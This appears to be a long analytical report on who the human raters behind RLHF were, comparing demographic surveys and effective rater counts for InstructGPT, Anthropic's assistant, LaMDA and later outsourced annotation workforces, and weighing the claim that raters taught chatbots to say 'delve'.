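| Under 35 | 14 of 19 | 35% | 87.5% |
| With a degree | 17 of 19 | 42.5% | 95% |

The extremes are unlikely. If the 18 people who gave a nationality were a random draw from the 40, a 95% confidence interval for the Filipino share would run from 10% to 40%. But they were volunteers and may not have been typical. OpenAI sent a questionnaire about the job with the demographic survey, and all 19 respondents said they were glad to have done the work. Perhaps all 40 were glad, but unhappy contractors may have ignored the survey.

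This pool differs from Delphi's however the raters who did not answer are counted. If they were all white, the InstructGPT pool would be 67.5% white, while the least white of Delphi's three documented pools was 76.9% white. At most 62.5% of the InstructGPT raters were American, while at least 94% of the workers in Delphi's two largest pools lived in the US or had spent ten years there. The InstructGPT count is only "about 40", but even with 45 raters the highest possible white share would be 71%, still below the lowest in Delphi's documented pools.

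These limits apply to the raters, not to their choices. Ouyang and colleagues do not say how many comparisons each rater contributed. A few Americans could have done most of the ranking, which would make the preference data largely American even though the pool was not.

### The summarisation pool of 2020

OpenAI had relied less on Asia for its earlier summarisation project, for which Stiennon and colleagues recruited workers through Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge. During paid training, new workers compared summaries and, for some pairs, immediately learned which one the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. By the end, labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of a test set, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another.

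That project had its own voluntary survey, with 21 respondents.

| Share of those who answered | Summarisation, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 45% | 17% |
| Filipino | 30% | 22% |
| Bangladeshi | not listed | 22% |
| White | 43% | 32% |
| Southeast Asian | 24% | 53% |
| Women | 62% | 44% |
| With a degree | 86% | 89% |

Stiennon and colleagues concluded that their labellers were varied but more likely to be white and American. Nine of their 20 respondents were American, compared with three of the 18 InstructGPT respondents, but the numbers are so small that the difference could be chance ($p \approx 0.09$ on Fisher's exact test, treating the respondents as random samples). Some people may also have worked on both projects. The PRISM comparison leaves the total size of the 2020 pool blank, so limits like those for InstructGPT cannot be calculated.

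### How later papers misreport the survey

In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) treat the survey's respondents as the whole workforce. They write, citing a secondary source, that OpenAI's annotators are predominantly Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals, who make up 50% of all its crowdworkers. The survey found eight Filipinos and Bangladeshis among the 18 people who answered, or 44%. Their share of all 40 contractors could be anywhere from 20% to 75%. The survey also provides no information about the people OpenAI was employing in 2025.

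Readers can also easily mistake the nationality answers for places of residence. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* correctly separates the 40 participants from the 19 respondents, but a caption to its comparison with earlier pools refers to countries of residence. The InstructGPT labellers were asked their nationality, so a Filipino living in Texas would count as Filipino. The mistake is understandable because Ouyang and colleagues describe their labellers as mostly English-speaking people living in the US or Southeast Asia, though they give no percentages for this.

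González Barman and colleagues, the philosophers who argued for more varied raters, also seem to have confused InstructGPT's raters with those in the 2020 summarisation survey. They reprint the InstructGPT table in full but describe its raters as "almost half American and a third Filipino". Those proportions fit the 2020 survey, where 45% were American and 30% Filipino. The error matters for their argument because it makes InstructGPT's raters look much more American than the table suggests. The table does support their broader complaint that almost all the raters were educated.

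### The test on held-out raters

The contractors who trained InstructGPT also judged it, so a high score might only have shown that the model pleased the people it had learned from. OpenAI tested for this in two ways.

The first used the unscreened raters, who had produced none of the training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training raters, who chose the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time. This is good evidence that the model was not simply fitted to 40 people's quirks. But the comparison was easy. When a user asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with more story prompts, and InstructGPT wrote the story. People from almost any background would choose the story, so agreement on pairs like this is weak evidence that they share values.

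For the second test, OpenAI divided its training raters into five groups and, holding out each group in turn, trained a reward model on the other four groups' choices and used it to predict the held-out group's. The reward models predicted the held-out raters' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. Guessing would give 50%, so about seven-eighths of the improvement over guessing held for new raters. The raters agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so the models could not be expected to do much better.

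This shows that no small subset of the contractors determined what the reward model learned. It can't show that the model would predict the choices of people outside the pool, because every held-out rater came through the same vendors and passed the same screening test. If OpenAI formed the groups at random, each probably also had a similar mix of nationalities. Neither check would have detected a preference that all 40 raters shared but few other people did.

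Training a reward model on labels from, say, the American and Bangladeshi raters and testing it on labels from the Filipinos would have been more revealing. But the survey was anonymous, so nobody can match its answers to the labels. Ouyang and colleagues call their study preliminary and say more work is needed on broader groups of users and on inputs where people disagree.

### Whose preferences the model follows

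Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the raters' choices also reflected their instructions and the fact that they were doing a paid job. During training, the instructions required them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. A rater who disapproved of a request was still supposed to reward a helpful answer, which would have made some differences in values between raters less visible in their ratings.

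The instructions also seem to have affected InstructGPT itself, which sometimes hedges instead of giving a simple answer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there were too many factors to be sure. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly because they told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims. If so, the researchers caused some of the hedging that users might attribute to timid raters.

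OpenAI's customers had influence too, because they wrote about 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model (the contractors wrote the rest). These customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees, so they were skewed towards the company's social networks. Customers also don't always want what is good for the people who use their products. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a model that maximises the time people spend on a platform.

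They also suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. The idea is appealing, but a pool of 40 is too small for it. Only two respondents were Black, so deferring to Black raters might have meant deferring to two people.

### How often the raters judged moral questions

Unlike Delphi's crowdworkers, InstructGPT's contractors rarely had to judge moral questions. They labelled what each prompt asked for, and marked 1.1% of the reward-model training prompts as requesting a moral judgement. OpenAI changed its labelling categories during the project, so not every prompt has this label. If the labelled prompts are typical, about 365 of the 33,207 prompts requested a moral judgement, or roughly nine for each contractor. Each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairwise choices, so the reward model learned from roughly 2,200 to 13,000 choices on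 such prompts, compared with 1.7 million examples in the Commonsense Norm Bank.

Raters' values can influence their choices on other prompts as well. About 7.7% of the prompts (an estimated 2,560) asked for opinionated content and 6.9% (an estimated 2,290) contained sensitive content, with an unknown overlap. A rater's views might also affect how they rank two rap lyrics or two advertisements aimed at parents. Even so, at least four-fifths of the prompts seem to have involved neither opinions nor sensitive subjects. InstructGPT had far less to learn from its raters about moral questions than Delphi did, so its answers to them must depend more on what the reward model generalised from other kinds of prompt and on the internet text that trained GPT-3.

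## Anthropic's and Google's early rater pools

In 2022 Anthropic trained an assistant on about 162,000 comparisons, and in roughly 44,000 of them (27%) the rater had chosen the more harmful of two responses. Google published LaMDA, a family of chatbots, the same year. Both companies recruited raters in the United States, but Anthropic's were mostly white, as Delphi's were, while only 41% of those who labelled LaMDA's responses for safety were white.

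### How Anthropic recruited its raters

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had workers hold open-ended conversations with a language model, which offered two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, workers chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, a practice called red teaming, and chose the more harmful response. The reward model learned from the harmlessness data to score the other response higher.

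Anthropic's workers also wrote the prompts, whereas most of InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Anthropic's pool therefore influenced which subjects came up as well as which answers were preferred.

Anthropic began with US-based Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who held the site's Masters qualification, which Amazon gives to workers with a good record. The researchers also tried the site's general and international workers and thought their data was considerably worse, based on spot-checks rather than a systematic study. About 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, so the researchers assessed only those people, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were.

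Anthropic vetted workers on Upwork much as it had on Mechanical Turk. This produced a group of about 30 "select" workers, half from each site, who regularly received high-priority tasks. The Mechanical Turk half usually supplied 80–85% of the group's weekly comparisons. These workers opted into more work and, because they were paid per task, had a reason to finish conversations quickly. A larger group of Masters workers mostly did red teaming.

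OpenAI had screened candidates partly on whether they agreed with its researchers. Anthropic instead screened for writing ability, guessing that people who write well also judge well. This selects less for the researchers' opinions, though it may favour educated people and native English speakers.

The researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 examples and found about 63% agreement, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's summarisation labellers had reached 77%. Bai and colleagues suspect that their sample was unusually hard. As with OpenAI's screening test, low agreement could also reflect carelessness or different values.

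Workers could also say how strongly they preferred a response. Anthropic discarded the comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, so a group with mild views on a subject would have lost more of its comparisons than a group with strong views.

### Leaving workers to define "helpful" and "harmful"

Anthropic mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. When raters supply the definitions, their backgrounds can affect the result more.

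The workers saw written instructions with examples, and the select workers discussed difficult cases with the researchers on Slack. The guidance was firmest about honesty. Workers were never to reward the assistant for inventing a fare when a user asked the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. The assistant was also supposed to be polite and to refuse highly inappropriate requests.

Guidance on harm was much looser. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) deliberately left "harmful" undefined in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, the companion study of the red-teaming data, because the concept is complex and subjective. So workers had the most freedom in judging harm, where people from different backgrounds seem most likely to disagree, and less in judging invented air fares, which almost everyone dislikes.

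### Who Anthropic's workers were

Anthropic sent both groups an anonymous demographic survey. The percentages below come from the counts that Bai and colleagues report.

| | General workers (115 answers) | Select workers (28 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 81.7% | 67.9% |
| Black | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| Asian | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Hispanic | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Other | 1.7% | 14.3% |
| Women | 52.2% | 46.4% |
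| Under 35 | 25.2% | 46.4% |
| 45 or over | 39.1% | 10.7% |
| With a degree | 64.3% | 71.4% |

Almost all the select workers answered, so their figures are much more reliable than InstructGPT's. If there were exactly 30 select workers, between 63% and 70% were white, regardless of how the two who did not answer would have responded. The published results do not cover politics or religion, which might predict judgements of harm better than race does.

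The select workers were younger than the general workers, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. It may reflect who works on Upwork more than which conversations Anthropic preferred. The difference in the white share could be due to chance, since it would almost disappear if four more of the 28 select workers had been white.

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' documentation, describes Anthropic's labellers as 68% white, with more than 70% holding a degree. It repeats the figures for the 28 select workers, which leave out the general workers, who did much of the red teaming and were 82% white. The figures also describe the workforce in 2022, and Anthropic has since said that outside platforms manage its data workers.

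Ganguli and colleagues studied 324 US-based red-teamers, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. Their demographic table covers 115 people and has the same counts as the general column above, so the two papers are not independent evidence. In their text, however, they report that 79% were white and 66% had a degree, which doesn't match the 115 answers. With the 28 select workers added, 113 of the 143 respondents were white (79%) and 94 had a degree (66%), so they probably combined the two groups.

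They compare these figures with the US Census, in which 75.8% of people are white and 32.9% have a degree. The pool's share of white people is 1.04 times the census share and its share of graduates is 2.0 times, so the pool looks close to the population on race but far from it on education.

The comparison on race probably understates the skew. The Census asks about Hispanic origin separately from race, so its 75.8% includes white Hispanic people, whereas Anthropic's survey listed "Hispanic" and "white" as alternatives. White people who are not Hispanic were about 59% of the US population at the time, and using that figure would raise the ratio from 1.04 to 1.3. Some Hispanic workers may have ticked "white", which would put the true ratio between the two. Still, only two of the 143 respondents identified as Hispanic, compared with about 19% of the US population.

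### The effective number of raters

A demographic table counts each worker once, but some workers supply hundreds of times as many training comparisons as others. Ganguli and colleagues found that about 50 of their roughly 300 workers made about 80% of the red-team attacks. The pool size of 324 therefore overstates how many people's judgement the data reflects.

The effective number of raters corrects for this. If worker $i$ supplies a share $s_i$ of the data, it is

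$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

If 100 workers contribute equally, each has a share of 0.01. The squared shares add up to 0.01, and the effective number of workers is the reciprocal of that sum, 100. If one worker does everything, the effective number is 1.

The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. Suppose each worker's judgement is the population's average plus a personal deviation, and the deviations are independent with variance $\sigma^2$. If each judgement is weighted by the worker's share of the work, $s_i$, the pool's average has variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i s_i^2$, or $\sigma^2 / N_{\text{eff}}$. The deviations therefore cancel out only as well as they would in a pool of $N_{\text{eff}}$ people who did equal amounts of work.

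For the red-teamers, assume first that work was even within each group. The 50 prolific workers each supplied 1.6% of the attacks (80% divided by 50), and the other 274 each supplied about 0.07%. Then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{50 \times 0.016^2 + 274 \times 0.00073^2} \approx \frac{1}{0.0128 + 0.00015} \approx 77$$

The 274 less active workers raise the effective number only from 50 to 77. The true figure can't be higher than 77, because any unevenness within either group increases the sum of the squared shares and so lowers the effective number. If one of the 50 had carried out 10% of all the attacks and the other 49 had split the group's remaining 70% equally, the effective number would be about 50.

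The same calculation gives ceilings for other pools.

| Pool | People | How the work was divided | Effective number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first Mechanical Turk workers | Total not reported | About 20 people did 80% | 31 |
| Anthropic's select workers | About 30 | Half of them did 80–85% | 20–22 |
| Anthropic's red-teamers | 324 | About 50 people did 80% | 77 |
| InstructGPT's contractors | About 40 | Not reported | 40 |
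| Social Chemistry's workers (Delphi) | 137 | Not reported | 137 |

The last two rows are calculated as if everyone did equal work, which is unlikely, so the true numbers are probably well below these. Anthropic's select workers had an effective number of only about 20, so averaging their ratings still leaves a good deal of individual taste in the result.

Head counts can be just as misleading about demographic composition. Suppose exactly 79% of the 324 red-teamers, or 256 people, were white. White workers would then have carried out 95% of the attacks if all 50 prolific workers were white, and 19% if none were. Neither extreme is plausible, but nobody can narrow the range because the survey was anonymous and Ganguli and colleagues could not link workers' demographics to their attacks.

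A high effective number wouldn't cure the skew, either, because views that most of the workers share don't cancel out.

### LaMDA's separate pools

In *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), Google's raters labeled one response at a time instead of choosing between two, and Google trained the model on these labels by supervised learning. LaMDA is therefore not an example of RLHF, but its raters still influenced what users saw. The model learned from their labels to predict whether a response was safe, and it used those predictions to discard candidate responses. Google also used the model's predictions of safety and quality to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue down to 800,000, then tuned the model further on those.

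Google had one group of people talk to LaMDA to produce conversations, some on sensitive topics and some designed to provoke unsafe responses. Another group labelled the responses for safety. Google published demographics for these two groups, but not for the workers who rated whether responses were sensible, interesting or factually supported.

| | Conversation pool | Safety-labelling pool |
|---|---|---|
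| White | 62% | 41% |
| Black | 13% | 27% |
| Asian | 22% | 11% |
| Hispanic | 14% | 15% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | not listed | 13% |
| Women | 37% | 46% |
| Aged 25–34 | 56% | 34% |
| With a degree | 91% | 77% |

People could choose more than one ethnicity, so the columns can add up to more than 100%. The degree figures include two-year associate degrees, which makes them hard to compare with the Census figure that Ganguli and colleagues used.

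The conversation pool consisted of 106 volunteers and 20 crowdworkers. Its participants included Google employees, which may explain why the pool was so young, male and educated. Some volunteers took part more than once, and the table counts them each time. The other column describes the 116 people whose judgements of safety LaMDA learned. They came from a vendor that Google doesn't name.

Google says it made a particular effort to recruit a representative set of people, and the effort seems to have affected the safety pool. White people were under-represented even compared with the non-Hispanic white share of the population, while the Black share was about twice the national one. In the pool, 13% identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, several times their share of the population. Perhaps the vendor sought them out, or some respondents misread the option.

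Raters from a minority group can still be outvoted when the pool includes more of them. Three workers labelled each response, and it counted as safe if at least two of them found no violation under each of the safety objectives. Suppose that all Black raters, and no others, would notice that a certain remark is offensive. If Black raters make up 27% of the pool, the chance that at least two of three randomly assigned workers are Black is about 18%, compared with about 5% if they make up 13%. Google's recruitment would make the remark almost four times as likely to be labelled unsafe, but it would still be labelled safe more than 80% of the time.

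The example may exaggerate the problem, because LaMDA's raters worked from detailed rules. Google's researchers wrote 22 rules in three categories: risks of harm, unjust impacts on people, and misinformation or divisive opinion. One forbids financial advice about investments or taxes, so workers had to mark a tip on pensions unsafe even if they would have welcomed it. Four Google experts also labelled 100 conversations as a reference for checking the workers' answers.

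Rules like these leave less room for a rater's own values than Anthropic's open-ended instructions did, so if the two pools had been equally skewed, the skew should have mattered more at Anthropic. But detailed rules also give more influence to the people who write them. Thoppilan and colleagues describe their research team as varied in culture, discipline and profession, but they publish a demographic table only for the raters.

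"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" acknowledges that its workers may not resemble LaMDA's users and that people aged 25–34 are over-represented, which it attributes to how Google found participants. Google wrote the safety rules for an American context, and the paper leaves to later work whether the results hold elsewhere. It also does not examine patterns of disagreement between workers, so the published results cannot show whether Black and white raters, for example, labelled the same responses differently.

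They also don't think better recruitment alone would solve the problem, because they believe no single set of safety rules and labels can satisfy cultures whose norms conflict. They suggest choosing raters who mirror the intended users and involving the communities where a system will operate. For a chatbot with users worldwide, that would probably mean several rater pools and several sets of labels.

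### Which pools shared Delphi's platform

Anthropic recruited workers through Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that also supplied Delphi's crowdworkers. Mechanical Turk provided 95% of the 324 red-teamers and about half of the select workers, and that half did most of the select group's work. The other half came from Upwork, which OpenAI had also used for InstructGPT. LaMDA's safety raters may have come from Mechanical Turk too, but this can't be checked without the vendor's name.

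Anthropic's general workers were 82% white, and Delphi's documented pools were 77% to 89% white. The shared marketplace probably explains much of this similarity. Recruiting only in the United States does not explain it, because Google did the same and its safety pool was 41% white.

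## Outsourced annotation workforces since 2023

Since 2023, developers have disclosed much less about their raters while collecting more preference data. Anthropic trained its early assistant on about 162,000 comparisons and surveyed the people who made them. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, a family of chat models released in July 2023, but published neither the number of raters nor their demographics.

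### What developers disclose

Chalkidis surveyed the public documentation of six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He looked for answers to ten questions about each:

1. Which objectives should the model align with?
2. Who decided on those objectives?
3. Which objective takes priority when two conflict?
4. What do annotators have to do?
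5. How does the developer hire, select and prepare them?
6. Where do the prompts come from?
7. Does the developer filter the preference data?
8. How much preference data is there?
9. How does the developer use it in tuning?
10. Does the developer publish it?

He graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete by the standards of open science). The early GPT, Claude and Llama models received high grades, but the information about later models declined sharply or stopped. The fifth question covers raters' backgrounds.

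| Model family | Early documents on raters | Later documents, up to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Vendors, screening test, demographic survey | Nothing further from GPT-4 onwards |
| Claude | Recruitment sites, vetting, demographic survey | Outside platforms engage and manage the workers |
| Llama | Tests of language skills and of agreement with Meta's criteria | Vendors supply some human data |
| Gemini | Google considers gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" projects | Nothing further |
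| Gemma | Nothing | Nothing |
| Qwen | Nothing | Nothing |

The early Llama and Gemini entries may not describe preference raters, because Meta's tests were for people who wrote example responses and Google didn't specify which projects it meant.

Chalkidis links the decline to companies' growing focus on benchmarks and new capabilities, the use of AI-generated data, and a possible lack of anything new to report about human feedback. He doesn't rule out secrecy. Lack of novelty seems a poor reason to omit a head count and a list of nationalities, which would fit on half a page.

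The companies' legal disclosures in 2026 add little information about annotators. Under the EU's AI Act, developers summarise their training content on a standard form, which has sections for public datasets, licensed data, web crawling, user data and synthetic data but none for annotators. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company and its vendors create training data, and that "experienced professionals" helped with examples of real-world knowledge work, but does not name the vendors or give the workers' number, location or background. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the training material but gives no information about the people who supplied it.

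Anthropic also lists feedback that users send through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, chats that users allow it to use, and data that may come from employees' use of internal models. These users and employees can influence training without appearing in any survey of paid raters. Users who click the buttons may also differ from the many who never do.

Paid raters still make preference choices for recent models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on crowd workers, and ConductAtlas, a website that compares companies' policies, reproduces a passage from it. Anthropic says there that workers on data platforms help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It promises to use only platforms that share its commitment to fair pay and safe workplaces "regardless of location", but it names no country in the passage. In the card for Claude Opus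 5, Anthropic covers crowd workers in less than a page.

### How demographic data get lost

Developers now rarely recruit their own raters. They write the instructions and pay a vendor, which may hire staff in an outsourcing centre, recruit freelancers online or pass the work to another contractor. Workers choose between responses, the vendor checks their choices, and the developer receives a file of prompts, responses and choices.

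Demographic information can be lost at each step. A platform needs a worker's payment details but has little reason to ask about religion or politics. A vendor sells choices that meet a quality standard, so its contract may require it to pass on only a worker ID, and privacy law gives it a reason to withhold the rest. The developer may then merge files from several vendors and delete the IDs, because a standard reward model does not use them.

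Suppose a developer buys 60% of its comparisons from a vendor whose raters all live in the United States, and 40% from a vendor that won't say where its raters live (both figures are invented). The share of comparisons made by US residents could be anything from 60% to 100%. If neither vendor records age, the share made by people under 35 could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to fill these gaps. In *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce*, a Rest of World investigation, Wangari and Vaidyanathan report that outsourcing firms in the United States, Europe and Asia employ workers in 39 African countries. Contracts often limit what these firms can reveal. Some intermediaries did not sufficiently comply with legal requests for worker data, so researchers who simply ask for it probably won't get it either.

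The 39 countries are not a list of where preference data come from, because the investigation also covers other kinds of digital work.

### Ranking responses and labelling toxic text

Press accounts often merge jobs that influence a chat model in different ways.

| Job | What the worker produces | What it influences |
|---|---|---|
| Preference ranking | A choice between responses | The reward model, and through it the chatbot's answers |
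| Writing demonstrations | An example of a good response | What the model imitates before it meets the reward model |
| Toxicity labelling | A category for a text, such as hate speech | A filter that removes training text or blocks responses |
| Content moderation | A decision to keep or remove a user's post | Usually a social network |

In the best-known report on OpenAI's outsourced labour, *Time* magazine revealed in January 2023 that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text to help build a detector for toxic language. The report is good evidence about pay and working conditions, but it doesn't show that Kenyans chose between ChatGPT's responses.

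Workers' judgements about toxicity still affect the product. If labellers find a group's slang abusive, the filter may block responses that use it, and preference raters will never see them. A full account of demographic skew would have to include these workers but should count them separately.

ITWeb, a South African trade publication, describes young Kenyans labelling images, sorting objects, filtering toxic content and annotating scans. It names Appen, Sama, Remotasks and Scale AI as platforms that provide this kind of work in Africa. None of the four tasks is preference ranking. Scale AI supplied some of InstructGPT's raters, but a vendor's workers may do different tasks in different countries, such as ranking responses in one and labelling images in another.

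Techsoma, an African technology news site, reports that African workers on AI training platforms face pay gaps, abrupt terminations and access restrictions that workers in Western markets do not. These practices could change who rates. If a platform closes its accounts in one country, the rater pool changes immediately, and any demographic survey the developer has run is out of date.

Such reports show that much data work takes place in Africa and that some of it pays very little. Even together, they do not contain enough information to tabulate the vendors, countries, wages and qualifications for preference ranking alone. The developers and their vendors could probably compile such a table from their own invoices.

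### Paid specialists

General crowdworkers can tell whether a poem rhymes or an answer is polite, but they may struggle to spot a mistake in a tax return. González Barman and colleagues warn that evaluators may prefer short, simple answers to scientific questions even when those answers mislead, and a model trained on those preferences would learn to oversimplify. This is a strong reason to pay specialists, as OpenAI did with its "experienced professionals". OpenAI says these professionals created data, which could mean writing tasks and example answers as well as judging responses.

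A specialist pool will almost certainly be more skewed on education. Graduates already had a representation ratio of 2.0 among Anthropic's red-teamers, relative to the US population. If every specialist needs a degree, the ratio rises to 3.0 and the total variation distance on education rises from 0.33 to 0.67.

The effect on nationality is harder to predict. A vendor that needs lawyers qualified in New York will find mostly Americans, but one that needs programmers can recruit in dozens of countries. Replacing general workers in low-wage countries with licensed professionals could therefore make a pool more American again.

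Specialists may also be few. If 1,000 of them divide equally among 50 fields (again, invented figures), each field has 20, so the effective number of raters for a question about heart disease is at most 20. That is enough to check a dosage but may be too few to average out personal views on how bluntly a doctor should discuss a poor prognosis.

I expect these skews to matter little on factual questions, since competent chemists from Lagos and Boston should agree about a reaction. But there is no professional qualification for judging whether an answer about abortion is fair, so a developer who hires more specialists still has to decide who should judge such answers.

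### AI feedback and written principles

Some developers replace part of the human feedback with an AI model's judgements. In one version, they write a set of principles, show a model two responses, ask which follows the principles better, and record its choice in place of a rater's. In another, which Chalkidis describes, they prompt a model to follow the principles and treat its answer as better than one written without them.

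Anthropic presents its list of principles, which it calls a constitution, as a way to give Claude explicit values rather than values determined implicitly by human feedback. The list draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encourages the model to consider non-Western perspectives. Readers can object to a published principle, which they can't do with the unstated views of an anonymous rater.

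But the principles are general, and the model that applies them has to infer what a non-Western perspective would be from its training on internet text and perhaps on earlier raters' choices. Some of the old skew can therefore survive even if humans stop rating responses.

In the two-group example from the first section, a pool split equally between groups X and Y chose response A 55% of the time, and a model tuned on those choices with no penalty always gave A. Suppose that model becomes the judge and supplies 80% of the labels for a new model. The other 20% come from a new human pool that matches the world's adults, who chose A only 37.5% of the time. A then receives 87.5% of the labels ($0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.375$). Even if the judge reproduced the old 55% vote, A would still receive 51.5%. In both cases the reward model would score A higher, even though the new raters prefer B.

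Developers also reuse old preference data. Meta trained Llama 2's reward models on its own comparisons and on public datasets, including Anthropic's and one from OpenAI's summarisation project. Anthropic's mostly white American raters thus had some influence on a competitor's model, though they supplied at most about a tenth of the comparisons. Anthropic had first trained its own reward models on votes by users of Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, who had not applied to be raters.

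According to Chalkidis, Meta acknowledges that AI models generated most of the training data for Llama 3, and Alibaba relies heavily on AI-generated data for Qwen 2.5. For mathematics and code, developers can often check answers automatically, such as by running a program to see whether it works.

People still write the principles and safety policies, choose many of the prompts, attack the model to find weaknesses and judge the finished product. Some still rank responses. As automatic checks take over questions with verifiable answers, the remaining human choices may increasingly concern tone, safety and opinion. A rater's background is more likely to matter on these subjects, so the human contribution could become more skewed as it shrinks.

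Who writes the principles can also affect a model. Chalkidis describes a 2024 experiment by Huang and colleagues in which about 1,000 US adults helped draft a constitution. The resulting model showed less social bias on many measures than one that followed Anthropic's own constitution, and was more responsive on contentious topics. The experiment widened the group writing the principles but did not make it international.

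### Did African raters teach chatbots to "delve"?

In 2024, the journalist Alex Hern offered an explanation in the *Guardian* for ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "delve". He wrote that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and that the workers who trained chatbots had supplied examples in their own English. If he was right, the raters' backgrounds shaped the model in an unusually visible way.

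The explanation works only if African English uses "delve" unusually often, Africans did much of the relevant training work, and that work changed the model's vocabulary.

The evidence on African usage mostly goes against Hern. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, compared how often "delve into" appears in a large collection of online news from different countries. Malaysia, Hong Kong and India were among the places with the highest rates, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top. This does not completely refute Hern, because usage in news may differ from usage in business letters. Ugwuanyi also quotes a social media user who said that schools taught such words and that Nigerians used most of them in formal writing before AI. If so, "delve" could be ordinary in Nigeria without being more common there than in India.

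In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that spiked in medical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. They searched a collection of English varieties from around the world and found none in which these words were especially common. The test is weak for "delve" alone, because most varieties had only about a million words of text, and "delve into" appeared about 1.5 times per million words in Ugwuanyi's news data from before ChatGPT. At that rate, it would be expected once or twice per variety, far too few to compare Nigeria with Britain.

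There is also little evidence that Africans did much of the relevant work. Only one of the 18 InstructGPT contractors who gave a nationality was African, a Zimbabwean, while five were Bangladeshi or Indian. If "delve" did come from raters' English, the limited evidence fits South Asia slightly better. The Kenyan workers in *Time*'s report labelled toxic text, and those labels would not teach a model to write like the workers.

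The evidence that tuning affects vocabulary is stronger. Juzek and Ward ran human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them through untuned and tuned versions of Llama 2, and measured how unpredictable the text was to each model. Higher scores mean less predictable text. The untuned model scored 1.616 on the human abstracts and 1.633 on ChatGPT's, while the tuned model scored 1.051 and 0.886. Tuning had made ChatGPT's style more predictable to the model than human writing.

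In a later study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had tuned and untuned versions of Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 medical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the untuned model's text and 51.4 times in the tuned model's. Of 32 words that other researchers had linked to AI writing, 28 were also more common after tuning.

These comparisons suggest that the cause is something in the tuning process, but not necessarily the raters. During tuning, models also learn to imitate example responses. For recent Llama models, other AI systems wrote many of those examples, so a chatbot could have picked up the word "nuanced" from an older chatbot.

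Juzek and Ward ran two experiments to test whether people prefer such words. In the first, they asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the 21 words. The participants showed no significant preference overall, but when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, about 58% chose the other version. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated the word with AI, and they acknowledge that forcing ChatGPT to include particular words may have made the abstracts worse.

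Juzek and Ward's second experiment was larger and matched the hypothesis more closely, with 400 recruits, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. The recruits compared 30 pairs of abstracts that Llama had written. One abstract in each pair contained more of the words that had become common after tuning, but none contained "delve" or the other 20 words from the first study. After Juzek and Ward dropped careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the abstract with more of the tuned model's words.

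They report this difference as highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but its published significance test compares the average with zero instead of the 50% expected by chance. The model's estimate is 0.524, with a standard error of about 0.016, which gives a $p$-value of about 0.13 for the difference from 50% and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 56%. The preference may well be real, but the evidence is weaker than the main test suggests.

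A small preference could still have a large effect. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 52.4% vote share gives a reward gap of about 0.10. If the starting model produces both versions equally often and the penalty strength $\tau$ is 0.1, the tuned model produces the favoured version about 72% of the time.

The results for "nuanced" don't fit this explanation. It had the largest increase of any word after tuning, yet when the abstract with more of the tuned model's words contained "nuanced", participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time. Perhaps they had learned to distrust the word, as people had with "delve". If so, experiments run after ChatGPT became popular can't show what raters would have chosen in 2022.

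Neither experiment included a comparison group from Britain or the United States, so they cannot show that African or Asian raters like these words more than anyone else. Both also tested choices between finished texts, whereas Hern wrote about workers who supplied examples.

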